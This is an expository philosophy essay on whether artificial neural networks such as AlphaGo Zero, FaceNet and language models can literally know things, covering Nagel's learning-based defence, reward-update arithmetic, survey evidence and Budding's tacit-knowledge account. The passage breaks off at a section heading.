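# Can artificial neural networks know things? Knowledge attribution and the capacity to generalise

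## What it means to say that a neural network knows something

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples or rewards. Such networks play board games, match faces and answer questions in ordinary language, and the people who build them often use words like "know" to describe the results. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions can be literally true. The disagreement is partly about the networks and partly about what knowledge requires in general.

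The philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2021), in *Knowledge and Knowledge Attribution in Neural Networks*, takes two examples from the technical literature. The first is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program "discovered a remarkable level of Go knowledge" while playing against itself. They count standard corner sequences, endgame technique and the notion of territory as part of this knowledge, along with corner variants that nobody had known before. They add that the program came to understand "ladders" only late in its training, although human beginners learn these capturing sequences early. Nagel's second example is FaceNet, a Google system that researchers credit with learning to recognise people from photographs. Its makers, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015),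 describe this more technically in *FaceNet* as a learned mapping from face images to points in a mathematical space.

### Literal truth, metaphor and shorthand

Taken literally, the sentence about Go knowledge means that AlphaGo Zero is in the same kind of state as a person who knows Go, and it is false if AlphaGo Zero is not in that state. Taken metaphorically, it points to a likeness and commits the speaker to little more than "the sea is angry" does. Nagel also raises the possibility that such attributions are inappropriately anthropomorphic. This differs from calling them metaphors, because an anthropomorphic speaker means the sentence literally and is mistaken.

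The sentence can also be read as useful shorthand for predicting what the network will do. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) called it legitimate to ascribe knowledge to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He called it useful when it helps us to understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. The state of a running program is usually hard to observe, and a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, but anyone can work out roughly what a program will do from what it "believes" and "wants". Unlike a metaphor, this shorthand can be tested, because its predictions may fail. But even very simple machines qualify for it. McCarthy was content to say that thermostats have beliefs, and a critic of knowledge in machines can accept every useful ascription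 and still deny that any machine literally knows something.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people speak loosely when they say that a machine "knows" something. Their 513 participants read a story about Jarvis, the manager of some potato fields, and a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and in half the versions he knew about the pollution. Participants then rated four sentences side by side: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. If people spoke loosely about robots, they should have favoured the quotation marks or the talk of information when Jarvis was a robot. The ratings showed no such difference between robot, company and human. This is weaker evidence for the literal reading than it seems, because the story itself stated that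 Jarvis knew, so agreement may partly reflect careful reading. The story also introduced the robot as one "who can take his own decisions", which grants the agency that a sceptic would dispute. Stuart and Kneer themselves allow that people may be mistaken when they attribute mental states to machines.

Specialists are more divided. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 respondents, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, whether large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots, know things. Among the philosophers, 54% said these models do not and 11% said they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. More respondents accepted that such models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The sample is small and the opinions concern the models of 2024. Still, few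 respondents in either group objected to the idea of non-human knowers, so their doubts seem to be about something particular to these systems.

### Knowledge-that and know-how

Knowledge-that is knowledge of a fact, for instance that Paris is the capital of France. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the traditional analysis, on which a subject S knows that p when p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. Most epistemologists find the truth condition overwhelmingly plausible. Hillary Clinton did not win the 2016 US presidential election, so nobody knows that she won it, however confident they may have been. If engineers use "the model's knowledge" to mean whatever a model tends to output, including falsehoods, they are not talking about knowledge in the philosopher's sense.

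Truth is not enough for knowledge either. A person who correctly guesses the result of a coin toss did not know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* includes statements of this point by Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain. Nagel (2023), in *Seeking Safety in Knowledge*, finds it in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that the difference between knowledge and true opinion is one of the few things he knows. The justification condition is supposed to exclude lucky guesses, but, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963, it does not exclude all luck. Fierro and colleagues retell a well-known case of this type, in which John sees a dog in a field and takes it for a sheep, while a real sheep stands out of his sight. His belief that there is a sheep in the field is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right only by accident.

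Similar luck can affect tests of language models. Testers often count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may answer "Berlin" but switch to "Hamburg" when the tester rewords the sentence, in which case the correct answer depends partly on the phrasing. They also questioned a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about the platypus. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. Whether it knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition of knowledge. It does not if knowledge must be consistent with everything else the model believes, but it does if knowledge is a true belief with a sound rationale, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked.

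Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as swim or play the piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How* starts from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that know-how and knowledge of facts are distinct kinds of knowledge. Intellectualists reply that knowing how to do something is just knowing certain facts about how to do it.

The dispute matters here because AlphaGo Zero's knowledge of Go looks mostly like know-how. A move can be good or bad, but not true or false. If Ryle is right, a program might know how to play without believing anything, so we would not need to settle whether networks have beliefs in this case. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) takes roughly this view and counts game-playing AI as having know-how whether or not any layer of the network represents specific facts. Know-how, too,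 requires more than luck, since a beginner who wins one game by accident does not know how to play. FaceNet is a mixed case. It has an ability to tell people apart, but each time it uses that ability it produces a verdict, "same person" or "different person", which is true or false.

### How training works

Training usually starts from random weights, so the network's first outputs are useless. The training program feeds in an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions the outputs are usually close to the targets, and the engineers stop training.

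FaceNet turns a photograph x into a list of 128 numbers, f(x), which fixes a point on a sphere. Each training example consists of three photographs: an anchor a, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. Schroff and colleagues wanted the two pictures of one person to lie closer together than the pictures of different people, by at least a margin α, which they set at 0.2:

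‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The loss adds up the amounts by which the examples violate this inequality. Training used 100 to 200 million face images of about eight million people and took 1,000 to 2,000 hours of computing. After training, the system classifies two photographs as showing the same person if the distance between their points is below a threshold.

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy. Its network takes a board position and returns a set of move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of who will win. At each turn a search procedure uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and arrives at better move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the rules give the winner, z, as +1 or −1. The training program then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

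l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises departures from what the search recommended, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next round of search stronger, which supplies better targets. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, a margin that luck is unlikely to explain.

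It is less obvious whether the Go knowledge belongs to the network or to the whole program. Silver and colleagues trained a later version for 40 days. Its network alone, choosing the most probable move without search, was rated 3,055, while the network and search together were rated 5,185. On that scale, a gap of 200 points means the stronger side wins three games in four. Someone who attributes knowledge to the whole program is therefore attributing much more than someone who attributes it to the network.

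Once training is over, a network's weights usually stay fixed, so a mistake it makes in use does not change them unless engineers train it further. Some researchers are working on systems that keep learning in use. But "AlphaGo Zero learned Go" describes a process that has ended, whereas a human player who has learned Go can normally keep learning from later defeats.

### Three things that "generalisability" can mean

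People who ask whether a neural network generalises may mean whether it performs correctly on cases that were not in its training data. This is the usual technical sense, which learning theory defines exactly. Its opposite is memorisation, the storage of particular examples without a rule that covers new ones. To test FaceNet, a face-recognition network, Schroff and colleagues set aside about a million photographs of people who did not appear in the training set. These photographs came from the same distribution as the training data, so a good result on them would be little evidence of how the network performs on, for example, police sketches. On a separate public collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, FaceNet classified pairs of photographs correctly 99.63% of the time, which a table of stored faces could not have done.

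Transfer is the use of what was learned on one kind of task to do or learn another. FaceNet is a modest example, since the distances it uses to compare two photographs can also be used to sort a collection by person. AlphaGo Zero's weights, by contrast, do not help with chess.

A generalised capacity to learn is the ability to acquire new competences across many kinds of task and setting. A system can do very well on new cases and have almost none of this capacity. If someone adds a stranger's photograph to FaceNet's store, the system will then recognise that person, which is acquisition of a sort, but it will never acquire anything except more faces. An infant, by contrast, has few competences but a large capacity to gain them.

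The ability to self-learn, which Lyre's *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) calls the distinguishing feature of deep networks, may belong to the larger arrangement that produced the trained network rather than to the network itself. DeepMind later used a similar training procedure for chess, and McGrath and colleagues, quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, found evidence that the resulting AlphaZero network acquired human chess knowledge as it trained. The procedure and the engineers who set it up carried over from Go, but the chess network was new and started from random weights.

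### The argument from agency

These distinctions bear on an argument that makes the possibility of knowledge depend on a generalised capacity to learn:

1. Knowledge attributions are apt only for agents.
2. The agency in question requires a generalised capacity to learn.
3. Neural networks have (or lack) that capacity.
4. So neural networks can (or cannot) know things.

An agent is a system whose behaviour counts as its own doing, though accounts differ on what this requires. "Apt" has to mean literally true, because if it meant useful for prediction, McCarthy's thermostat would be a counterexample to premise 1.

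The negative version of the argument is stronger than the positive one. Premises 1 and 2 state necessary conditions: whatever knows is an agent, and any agent of the relevant sort can learn in a general way. If networks lack this capacity, it follows that they cannot know anything. Having it would not show that they can, because they might fail to meet other necessary conditions. The positive version therefore needs a further premise, that the capacity is sufficient for agency and that an agent of this sort can have knowledge. The word "networks" also covers both FaceNet and the latest language model, so showing that one network lacks the capacity does not show that they all do.

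Premise 3 is the empirical step, and the two versions of the argument simply contradict each other over it. Premise 2 comes under attack from two sides. *Transforming Agency*, a 2024 study of language models, <br>

covers both. On the functionalist accounts that *Transforming Agency* (2024) reviews, which define mental properties by what a system does with information, robots and ordinary software can be agents, and one such account asks only for capability and autonomy. A program might have both within a single narrow task. The same work turns to "4E" accounts, which tie the mind to a body and its dealings with its surroundings, and finds that their requirements make the agency of language models very doubtful. For someone who holds such an account, broad learning may be beside the point.

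Theories that tie knowledge to intellectual virtue give Premise 1 its best support. Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as true belief that arises out of acts of intellectual virtue, and she holds that such a virtue includes a desire for contact with reality. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) applies this definition to automated loops in which one program generates results and another checks them. It concludes that the results are not knowledge, however reliable they are, because nothing in the loop has that desire. The philosophers in Fierro and colleagues' survey also liked the virtue definition best, with 62% agreeing with it.

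Several positions reject premise 1 or do without it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) looks for tacit knowledge, which is knowledge of a rule that shapes a system's behaviour through its internal structure without being written down anywhere in the system. Whether a network has such knowledge depends on how it works inside. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) accepts that deep networks produce know-how but denies that they generally produce knowledge with a rationale, because they are too opaque. Ernest Sosa counts a belief as "animal knowledge" when it is true because the believer is competent. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) finds something with a similar structure in neural networks, though without the reflective knowledge that people have. Whether this contradicts premise 1 depends on whether a competence must belong to an agent.

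Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, grants networks a thin know-how within the domain of their training, but otherwise treats them as instruments and holds that the competence lies mainly in the human and technical practice that trains, checks and corrects them. Nagel defends attributing knowledge to networks on the basis of the features that machine learning shares with biological learning. How far this defence needs premise 1 depends on how much agency those features involve.

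## The defence of knowledge attributions from how networks learn

Nagel bases her defence on features that machine learning shares with biological learning, but the abstract of her 2021 talk does not list them. Her *CV* (2025) includes no published paper with the talk's title, so any fuller version of the argument is a reconstruction. The best sources for a reconstruction are both a later chapter on curiosity and the John Locke Lectures she gave at Oxford in 2023.

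In *Lecture 2*, Nagel (2023) makes the boldest claim, that artificial agents trained by reward "really do gain knowledge, in the epistemologist's sense of the word". She is more careful in the chapter *Natural curiosity* (2023), where she attributes mental states to artificial agents "for simplicity" and adds a footnote allowing readers who think that only living things have minds to treat such agents as useful models of minds. A reader who treats them only as models is no longer attributing knowledge to them literally, so the defence needs the bolder claim.

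### Knowledge as adaptation to reality

Nagel adopts the philosopher Timothy Williamson's definition of knowledge as the most general factive mental state. A mental state is factive if an agent can be in it only when its content is true. In *Lecture 1*, Nagel (2023) counts knowing, realising and seeing that something is so as factive, and believing, suspecting and hoping as non-factive.

On the traditional analysis, only the belief component of knowledge is mental, and truth is a further condition on the outside world. Nagel (2011) concedes in *Knowledge as a mental state* that most philosophers of mind accept something like this, although psychologists routinely list knowledge among the mental states. The philosophers reason that a mental state depends on what goes on inside the agent, whereas the truth of what someone knows usually depends on things outside the agent. Nagel replies that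 the sense that mental states are wholly internal is a natural illusion, like the feeling that a falling object moves by its own inner push. People judge what others know partly by working out how those people are related to their surroundings, for instance by following their gaze, so the state they attribute includes that relation.

*Natural curiosity* adds an account of how an agent gets into such a state. Learning adapts the agent to reality, and some of the resulting states persist because they are correct. On Nagel's view, these states are knowledge whether or not the agent can give reasons for them. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, however, argued in 2017 that knowledge is true belief for which the subject can produce an explicit justification, and concluded that machine-learning systems do not literally learn. Nagel replies by citing the philosopher Cameron Buckner's remark that,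 by this standard, children do not really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects. This is a good answer to the claim about learning, but it is less effective against someone who says that a child who learns to walk acquires a skill, and that knowledge of facts still requires reasons.

### How a reward changes an estimate

AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. Nagel's summary of this method follows the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The program, called the agent, receives an observation, such as a board position, and uses it to determine its current state. It then picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. The action leads to a new state and sometimes to a reward, which is a number. "Agent" is a technical term for any program that does this, and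 does not imply that the program acts in a richer sense.

An action may pay off only much later, so the agent needs some way to judge it now. For this it keeps an estimate of value, the total reward that it can expect on average from a state if it follows its policy. (Many programs store values for pairs of states and actions, but the arithmetic is similar.) Nagel describes the correction of these estimates in words. A common form of the rule is

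V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V is the agent's estimate for the state it has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V′ is its estimate for the state it has entered. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, can make later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it had expected before.

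Suppose α is 0.5, leaving the state always brings a reward of 1, and no later state follows, so V′ is 0. The estimate starts at 0.

| Visit | Estimate before | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error halves each time, so after n visits the estimate is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which approaches the true value of 1. If an earlier state leads to this one but has no reward of its own, then with γ = 1 its estimate stays at 0 in the first round and rises to 0.25 in the second and 0.5 in the third, because it moves towards the estimate for the state that comes after it. In this way, a reward at the end of a game can affect the choice of much earlier moves.

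The same rule also removes outdated estimates. If the reward stops after the third visit, the estimate falls from 0.875 to about 0.44 and then to 0.22. Nagel compares this with extinction in animals. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome while meat followed it, but soon stopped when the meat no longer came. AlphaGo Zero used a variant of the rule, since its training moved the forecast v towards the final result z by an amount that depended on the prediction error, z − v.

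### From accurate estimates to knowledge

A guess can be accurate too, so Nagel has to show that the trained program is right by more than luck. She imagines a chess program that starts with random valuations and happens to beat a weak opponent. A slightly different opponent would have won, and in training the program soon meets such opponents. With the numbers above, the lucky win raises the value of a move from 0 to 0.5, and a loss the next time, worth −1, lowers it to −0.25. After millions of varied games, most of the remaining valuations would also have been right against other opponents. Philosophers call this property safety. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have gone wrong by forming it that way, and Nagel, like Williamson and Ernest Sosa, holds that knowledge requires safety.

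Nagel concludes that AlphaZero, the chess-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, knows which move to take in many positions, especially late in the game. In these positions, the move it ranks highest is the best one in the current position and in every close position, meaning every position that the network groups with the current one. It can rank the moves correctly without having their exact values right. Nagel calls the ranking a factive mental state. It is factive because its truth explains why it became stable in training, and mental because it guides the choice of move.

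This resembles learning to know. A person who learns by experience which berries make her ill also ends up in a state that exists because the world is a certain way. But the resemblance has limits. The rule moves the estimate towards the average reward under the agent's policy in the situations it has met, and this matches the facts about good moves only if those situations are varied enough. The estimate also may not settle. If the reward comes at random half of the time, the true value is 0.5, but with α fixed at 0.5, each reward pushes the estimate to 0.5 or above and each failure to 0.5 or below, so it keeps fluctuating. Also, nothing in the arithmetic corresponds to having a reason or being aware of anything.

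Nagel's two conditions may also be too easy to meet. The metal strip in a thermostat bends because of the actual temperature, and the bend controls the heating. Nagel could reply that the thermostat never learned anything, but she allows in a footnote that artificial agents may have innate knowledge from their designers, such as the rules of chess. A better reply would be that AlphaZero groups positions it has never encountered by what matters for winning, while a thermostat responds to a single quantity. But this is a difference of degree, and Nagel does not say what degree knowledge requires.

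A further difficulty is that the network produces its wrong rankings from the same weights as its right ones, and there may be nothing inside the program that distinguishes them. If a right ranking is a factive state, it must be a different kind of state from a wrong one. Nagel can accept this because she already holds that knowing includes a relation to the environment. A philosopher who thinks that mental states are internal will instead say that AlphaZero has something like beliefs, which are often true, and ask what turns the true ones into knowledge. The defence therefore depends heavily on Nagel's general view of knowledge, which remains a minority view.

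So far the program has only known what to do. In *Lecture 4*, Nagel (2023) distinguishes model-free learning, which stores values for familiar choices, from model-based learning, in which the agent also learns how one state leads to another. A driver relies on model-free learning on a habitual route, and on model-based learning when she sees a roadblock ahead and works out a new way home. Nagel thinks that a model-based agent can know what is the case as well as what to do, which roughly matches the distinction between knowledge-that and know-how. She grants that its model will contain misconceptions early in training, but calls knowledge the "natural endpoint" of the process because errors in the model make reward harder to obtain. This is too optimistic about errors that don't affect reward. A false belief about a road the driver never needs can persist indefinitely.

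### Curiosity

Curiosity helps with this problem because it leads an agent to test expectations that no immediate reward depends on. Nagel argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge for its own sake and that many animals have it. Octopuses explore plastic toys equally often whether they are hungry or well fed, although hunger makes them handle food more. Nagel describes an experiment in which Hsee and Ruan (2016) left people alone for four minutes with trick pens. On average, participants clicked 4.16 pens that might or might not give an electric shock, 1.69 that were certain to be safe and 1.03 that were certain to shock.

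Peter Carruthers has objected that an animal without a concept of knowledge cannot want knowledge. Nagel replies that the animal only has to feel surprise. Surprise acts as a reward, and creatures that learn from prediction errors learn when events surprise them, so an animal that pursues surprise will usually gain knowledge. But an illusion may surprise the animal and leave it with a false belief instead.

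Programmers can build a version of this into a network. Pathak and colleagues (2017), in work that Nagel discusses, trained a model to predict the outcome of each action and used the size of its errors as the reward r. The model gets better at predicting while the reward steers the agent towards places where the predictions still fail, and Nagel thinks that this opposition helps the agent gain knowledge faster. If every surprise were rewarded, an agent could watch leaves move in the wind forever without being able to predict them. Pathak and colleagues therefore had the model predict only features that bear on the agent's actions. Such agents can still get stuck if they can flip coins or switch a television to random channels.

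The benefits are greatest where rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, random play reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. An average person scores about 4,700 points. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learned only from the game score, scored no points after a million rounds of training. Agents driven by curiosity, however, do well. Chess is easier in this respect because the whole board is visible and a game lasts about 40 moves a side.

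Nagel argues that AlphaZero has knowledge even though it has no curiosity, so on this view curiosity speeds up adaptation to reality but is not required for knowledge. This conflicts with Zagzebski's theory, on which a knower must desire contact with reality. A curious network might have something that plays part of the role of that desire, but Nagel's case for AlphaZero is incompatible with requiring it.

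### Networks trained once on fixed data

Much of the comparison with animals does not apply to FaceNet, which never explored anything or received a reward and learned from photographs its makers had chosen in advance. Nagel (2023), in *Lecture 5*, nevertheless argues that it can recognise people in the sense that implies knowledge. Here the reconstruction has to rely on learning from error, which does not need rewards. Her clearest example is DeepFace, a network from 2014 that trained on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people. For each photograph it assigned a probability to every identity, and the error signal was the negative logarithm of the probability it had given the right one. A probability of 0.5 for the right person produces an error of about 0.69, while 0.99 produces about 0.01. Training thus pushes the network towards certainty about the right answer. To discourage reliance on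 accidental details of the photographs, the training program also switched off about half of the neurons in one layer at random on each cycle.

Nagel then applies the safety condition to FaceNet. The network recognises the person in a photograph when the photograph's point lies closer to the points of that person's other photographs than to anyone else's. A slightly different photograph would therefore still have produced the right answer. She limits the claim to people whose faces are distinctive enough, which excludes identical twins.

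The parallel with human learning is partial. Nagel cites evidence that primates learn to recognise faces through the same statistical processes they use for other objects. But people learn a face by watching it move, in a context that makes clear it belongs to one person throughout, rather than from a thousand labelled photographs. In *Lecture 6* she draws a similar contrast with DALL-E 2, a network that makes pictures from descriptions. It acquired its sense of what a giraffe looks like by scanning labelled images, whereas people become good judges of where others are looking by interacting with them when the direction of their gaze matters for action.

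Fixed data also leave the network dependent on its labels. FaceNet's loss measures agreement with the labels, whether or not they are correct, so if the labels consistently mixed up two people, training would make the network's verdicts about them stable but wrong. The truth of its verdicts can explain their stability only if the labels are accurate. This dependence need not rule out knowledge, because people also learn many names from others, and can gain knowledge this way if their informants know.

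Attributions of knowledge to language models are harder to defend on these grounds. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of an existing text, so when the text repeats a popular misconception, predicting the misconception counts as correct. A state that reproduces a misconception can be as stable as one that reproduces a truth. Later training that rewards only verified answers, for example in mathematics, makes the case more like AlphaZero's, but only for the kinds of answer that are checked.

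The safe region also has limits. Nagel draws on Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), who argue that brains and artificial networks often fit dense data directly instead of finding a few underlying rules. Such models can be very accurate within the range their data cover and still fail outside it. On her own account, then, anyone who attributes knowledge to FaceNet should state the range of faces and photographs for which the attribution holds. The weaknesses researchers have found in strong Go programs raise the same issue for knowledge of Go.

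### Whether the network must keep learning

A frozen network, one whose weights no longer change, does not respond to its errors. In the earlier example, its estimate would stay at 0.875 after the reward stopped. Nagel values extinction because it protects animals from coincidences and from changes in the world, and a frozen network has lost that protection.

But her definition does not require the protection to continue. A ranking counts as knowledge because its truth explains how it became stable in training, and that still holds after training ends. A person who can no longer form new memories may still know the capital of France. The rules of chess do not change, so a frozen ranking that was safe remains safe. Where the facts do change, the network may end up with a false state, which factivity already excludes from knowledge.

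One optional part of the account fits frozen networks badly. To explain what an agent's representations are about, Nagel suggests, as one possibility, Buckner's theory that a representation's content is what it would indicate at the end of its most likely course of revision. But a frozen network's representations are not revised. A defender of the account could appeal to the revisions that would happen if training resumed, or choose a different theory of content.

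This also shows that the defence involves little agency. AlphaZero selects actions, but each trained network plays only one game, so Nagel's view of it is incompatible with the premise that a knower must have a generalised capacity to learn. FaceNet does not select actions, so if it knows whose face is in a photograph, either some knowers are not agents or the word "agent" applies to almost any program that gives answers.

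### Whether the attributions are only metaphor

If Nagel is right, attributions of knowledge to networks can be literally true. Experiments on ordinary speakers test what people mean by them, which is a separate issue. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment with Jarvis and the polluting fertiliser, people did not favour weaker wording for the robot. Their preferences among the four wordings did not depend significantly on the kind of agent (p = 0.39), and the estimated effect was very small. Whether the story said that Jarvis knew had by far the largest influence on the ratings. The lack of a significant effect of agent type does not prove that people see no difference, but it does not support the idea that they speak of robots' knowledge only as a figure of speech.

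Stuart and Kneer also varied whether the pollution harmed anyone. When Jarvis knew about the side effect and a dry season then led to serious illness, participants gave the robot lower ratings for knowledge than the human (p = 0.027). When rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill, the ratings hardly differed (p = 0.91), although the weather could not have changed what the robot knew beforehand. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people play down the robot's guilt after a disaster because they want to hold a human responsible. If so, people are partly judging blame when they say what a machine knows. However, the overall analysis found no significant interaction between the kind of agent and the outcome, so this difference needs replication.

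In Fierro and colleagues' 2024 survey, specialists, especially the philosophers, were far more doubtful, but they were asked about existing language models, not a fictional robot that makes its own decisions. Nagel's account of how people detect knowledge gives another reason for caution about both sets of answers. *Lecture 5* proposes that people learn to recognise knowledge much as they learn to recognise faces, from many examples, and that they see someone as knowing a fact when the case is closer to familiar examples of knowledge than to familiar examples of ignorance. Most of those examples come from dealing with other people. Neural networks are well outside that range, where her account predicts that the skill will be least reliable.

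## Accounts that ask for internal structure or skill and not for agency

Nagel's defence depends on a network's history, because on her view a state counts as knowledge only if its truth explains how training made it stable. Other philosophers look instead at the finished network's internal structure or at what it can do. They don't first have to show that the network is an agent. Their standards differ a good deal, and so does the amount of generalisation each requires.

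### Rules that nobody wrote down

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* by Céline Budding takes its definition of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. In 1990 Davies was looking for something between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system such as Cyc, a hand-built database of facts and rules, has explicit knowledge of a rule because it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed. A system merely conforms to a rule if it gives the outputs the rule would give, however it arrives at them.

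Conforming to a rule is too easy to count as knowing it. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule its answers fit, but not what inside the network produces them. W. V. Quine raised a similar objection to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many sets of rules fit what people say, and if speakers cannot state any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the one that guides them.

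Davies's answer is that the internal causes of the behaviour decide the matter. He sets three constraints:

1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must represent something.
2. Causal systematicity: where several inputs lead to their outputs in a way that shows a common pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the system must be at work in all of them. Davies calls this mechanism a causal common factor.
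3. Syntactic structure: the inputs that share a meaning must also share a physical property, and this property must be what sets the common mechanism going. ("Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.)

### Two networks with the same outputs

Budding illustrates the constraints with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". Suppose there are six sentences, three about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Brandenburg Gate, and two networks that complete all six correctly.

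In the first network, one internal unit switches on whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower and leads to "Paris". Another switches on whenever a sentence mentions the Brandenburg Gate and leads to "Berlin". The second network has a separate route for each of the six complete sentences. An engineer changes one connection in each network so that that connection leads to "Rome".

| Sentence to complete | Both networks before | Two-step network after | Six-route network after |
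|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in … | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, go to … | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Eiffel Tower draws visitors to … | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is in … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Brandenburg Gate, go to … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| The Brandenburg Gate draws visitors to … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

Both networks meet the constraint of semantic description, since their sentences are about landmarks and cities. Only the two-step network is causally systematic. It also has syntactic structure, because the words "Eiffel Tower" switch on the unit that the three sentences share. The same words occur in the six-route network's inputs but have no separate effect there. The networks were indistinguishable by their outputs, but the engineer told them apart by intervening, and Davies can answer Quine in the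 same way.

A seventh sentence, "Tourists photograph the Eiffel Tower in …", would also separate the two networks. The two-step network completes it with "Paris", and the six-route network has no route for it. So success on new cases is evidence of the structure Davies requires, but not proof. A third network might store six sentences and complete a new one by copying the answer of the most similar stored sentence. It would probably get the seventh right without any common factor behind its three original answers. The structure does not guarantee success on new cases either, since a two-step network might fail to recognise the Eiffel Tower under the name "la dame de fer". Budding therefore treats generalisation as a symptom of tacit knowledge, which is defined in terms of causes.

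### Why Davies said no, and the evidence from edited models

Davies denied that ordinary neural networks have tacit knowledge, because he thought they do not meet the constraint of syntactic structure. Such networks represent an input as a pattern of activity across many units that varies with the context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" may produce slightly different patterns. If no single property is common to all the inputs about coffee, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism, so causal systematicity fails too.

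Budding replies that Davies asks for too much. Language models begin with an embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and gives words with similar meanings vectors that are close together. She proposes that this closeness is enough, provided it leads similar inputs into the same processing. The first layer of most language models gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, although later layers mix in the context. For a repeated word, these models therefore come closer to Davies's original demand than Budding's reply requires. Paraphrases are harder because they may share a meaning but hardly any words.

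The proviso matters because inputs that share an identical property which triggers a mechanism are guaranteed to be processed the same way, but two neighbouring vectors might not be. Budding therefore has to show, from evidence about the internals of real models, that similar inputs do get similar processing. She relies mainly on experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model.

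Meng and colleagues first looked for the parts of a model that affect its recall of a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disturbed the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece until the answer came back. Activity in certain middle layers mattered most. They took these layers to work like a key-value memory, in which the landmark's name produces a key and the layer returns a value carrying what the model has stored about the landmark.

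They then rewrote the value. In a simplified form, the layer is a table of weights W that turns a key k into the value Wk. To make k produce a new value v*, the editor replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

so that W′k = v*. For any other key q, the value changes by the same amount multiplied by kᵀq / kᵀk, which measures how far q overlaps with k. If k is (1, 0), a reworded sentence with the key (0.9, 0.1) receives 90% of the change, and an unrelated sentence with the key (0, 1) receives none. (Meng and colleagues' own formula also corrects for the keys that other facts use.) The arithmetic shows why closeness could do the job of Davies's identical property. It also turns common processing into a matter of degree.

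After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a causally systematic model should also give the new answer to paraphrases and leave its answers about other landmarks unchanged. Meng and colleagues measured both, calling the first generalisation and the second specificity. Both measures are needed because a clumsy edit that made the model answer "Rome" to everything would score perfectly on generalisation and very badly on specificity. The two-step network in the small example above scores 100% on both. Budding reports that GPT-J scored high on generalisation and relatively high on specificity, though short of 100%, and she calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

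"Compelling" is too strong a word for this evidence, because Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere in the model succeeded about as well as edits where the tracing had located the fact. Changing an answer by editing a layer shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that it was producing the answer before the edit. Budding discusses this result and allows that a common factor may extend over several layers. That is possible, but the experiments would then no longer identify it. She also notes that single units often take part in many unrelated computations, so a common factor may have no clean boundary. The evidence does count against the view that the model works like the six-route network, because in that network the edit would not have spread to paraphrases.

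### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

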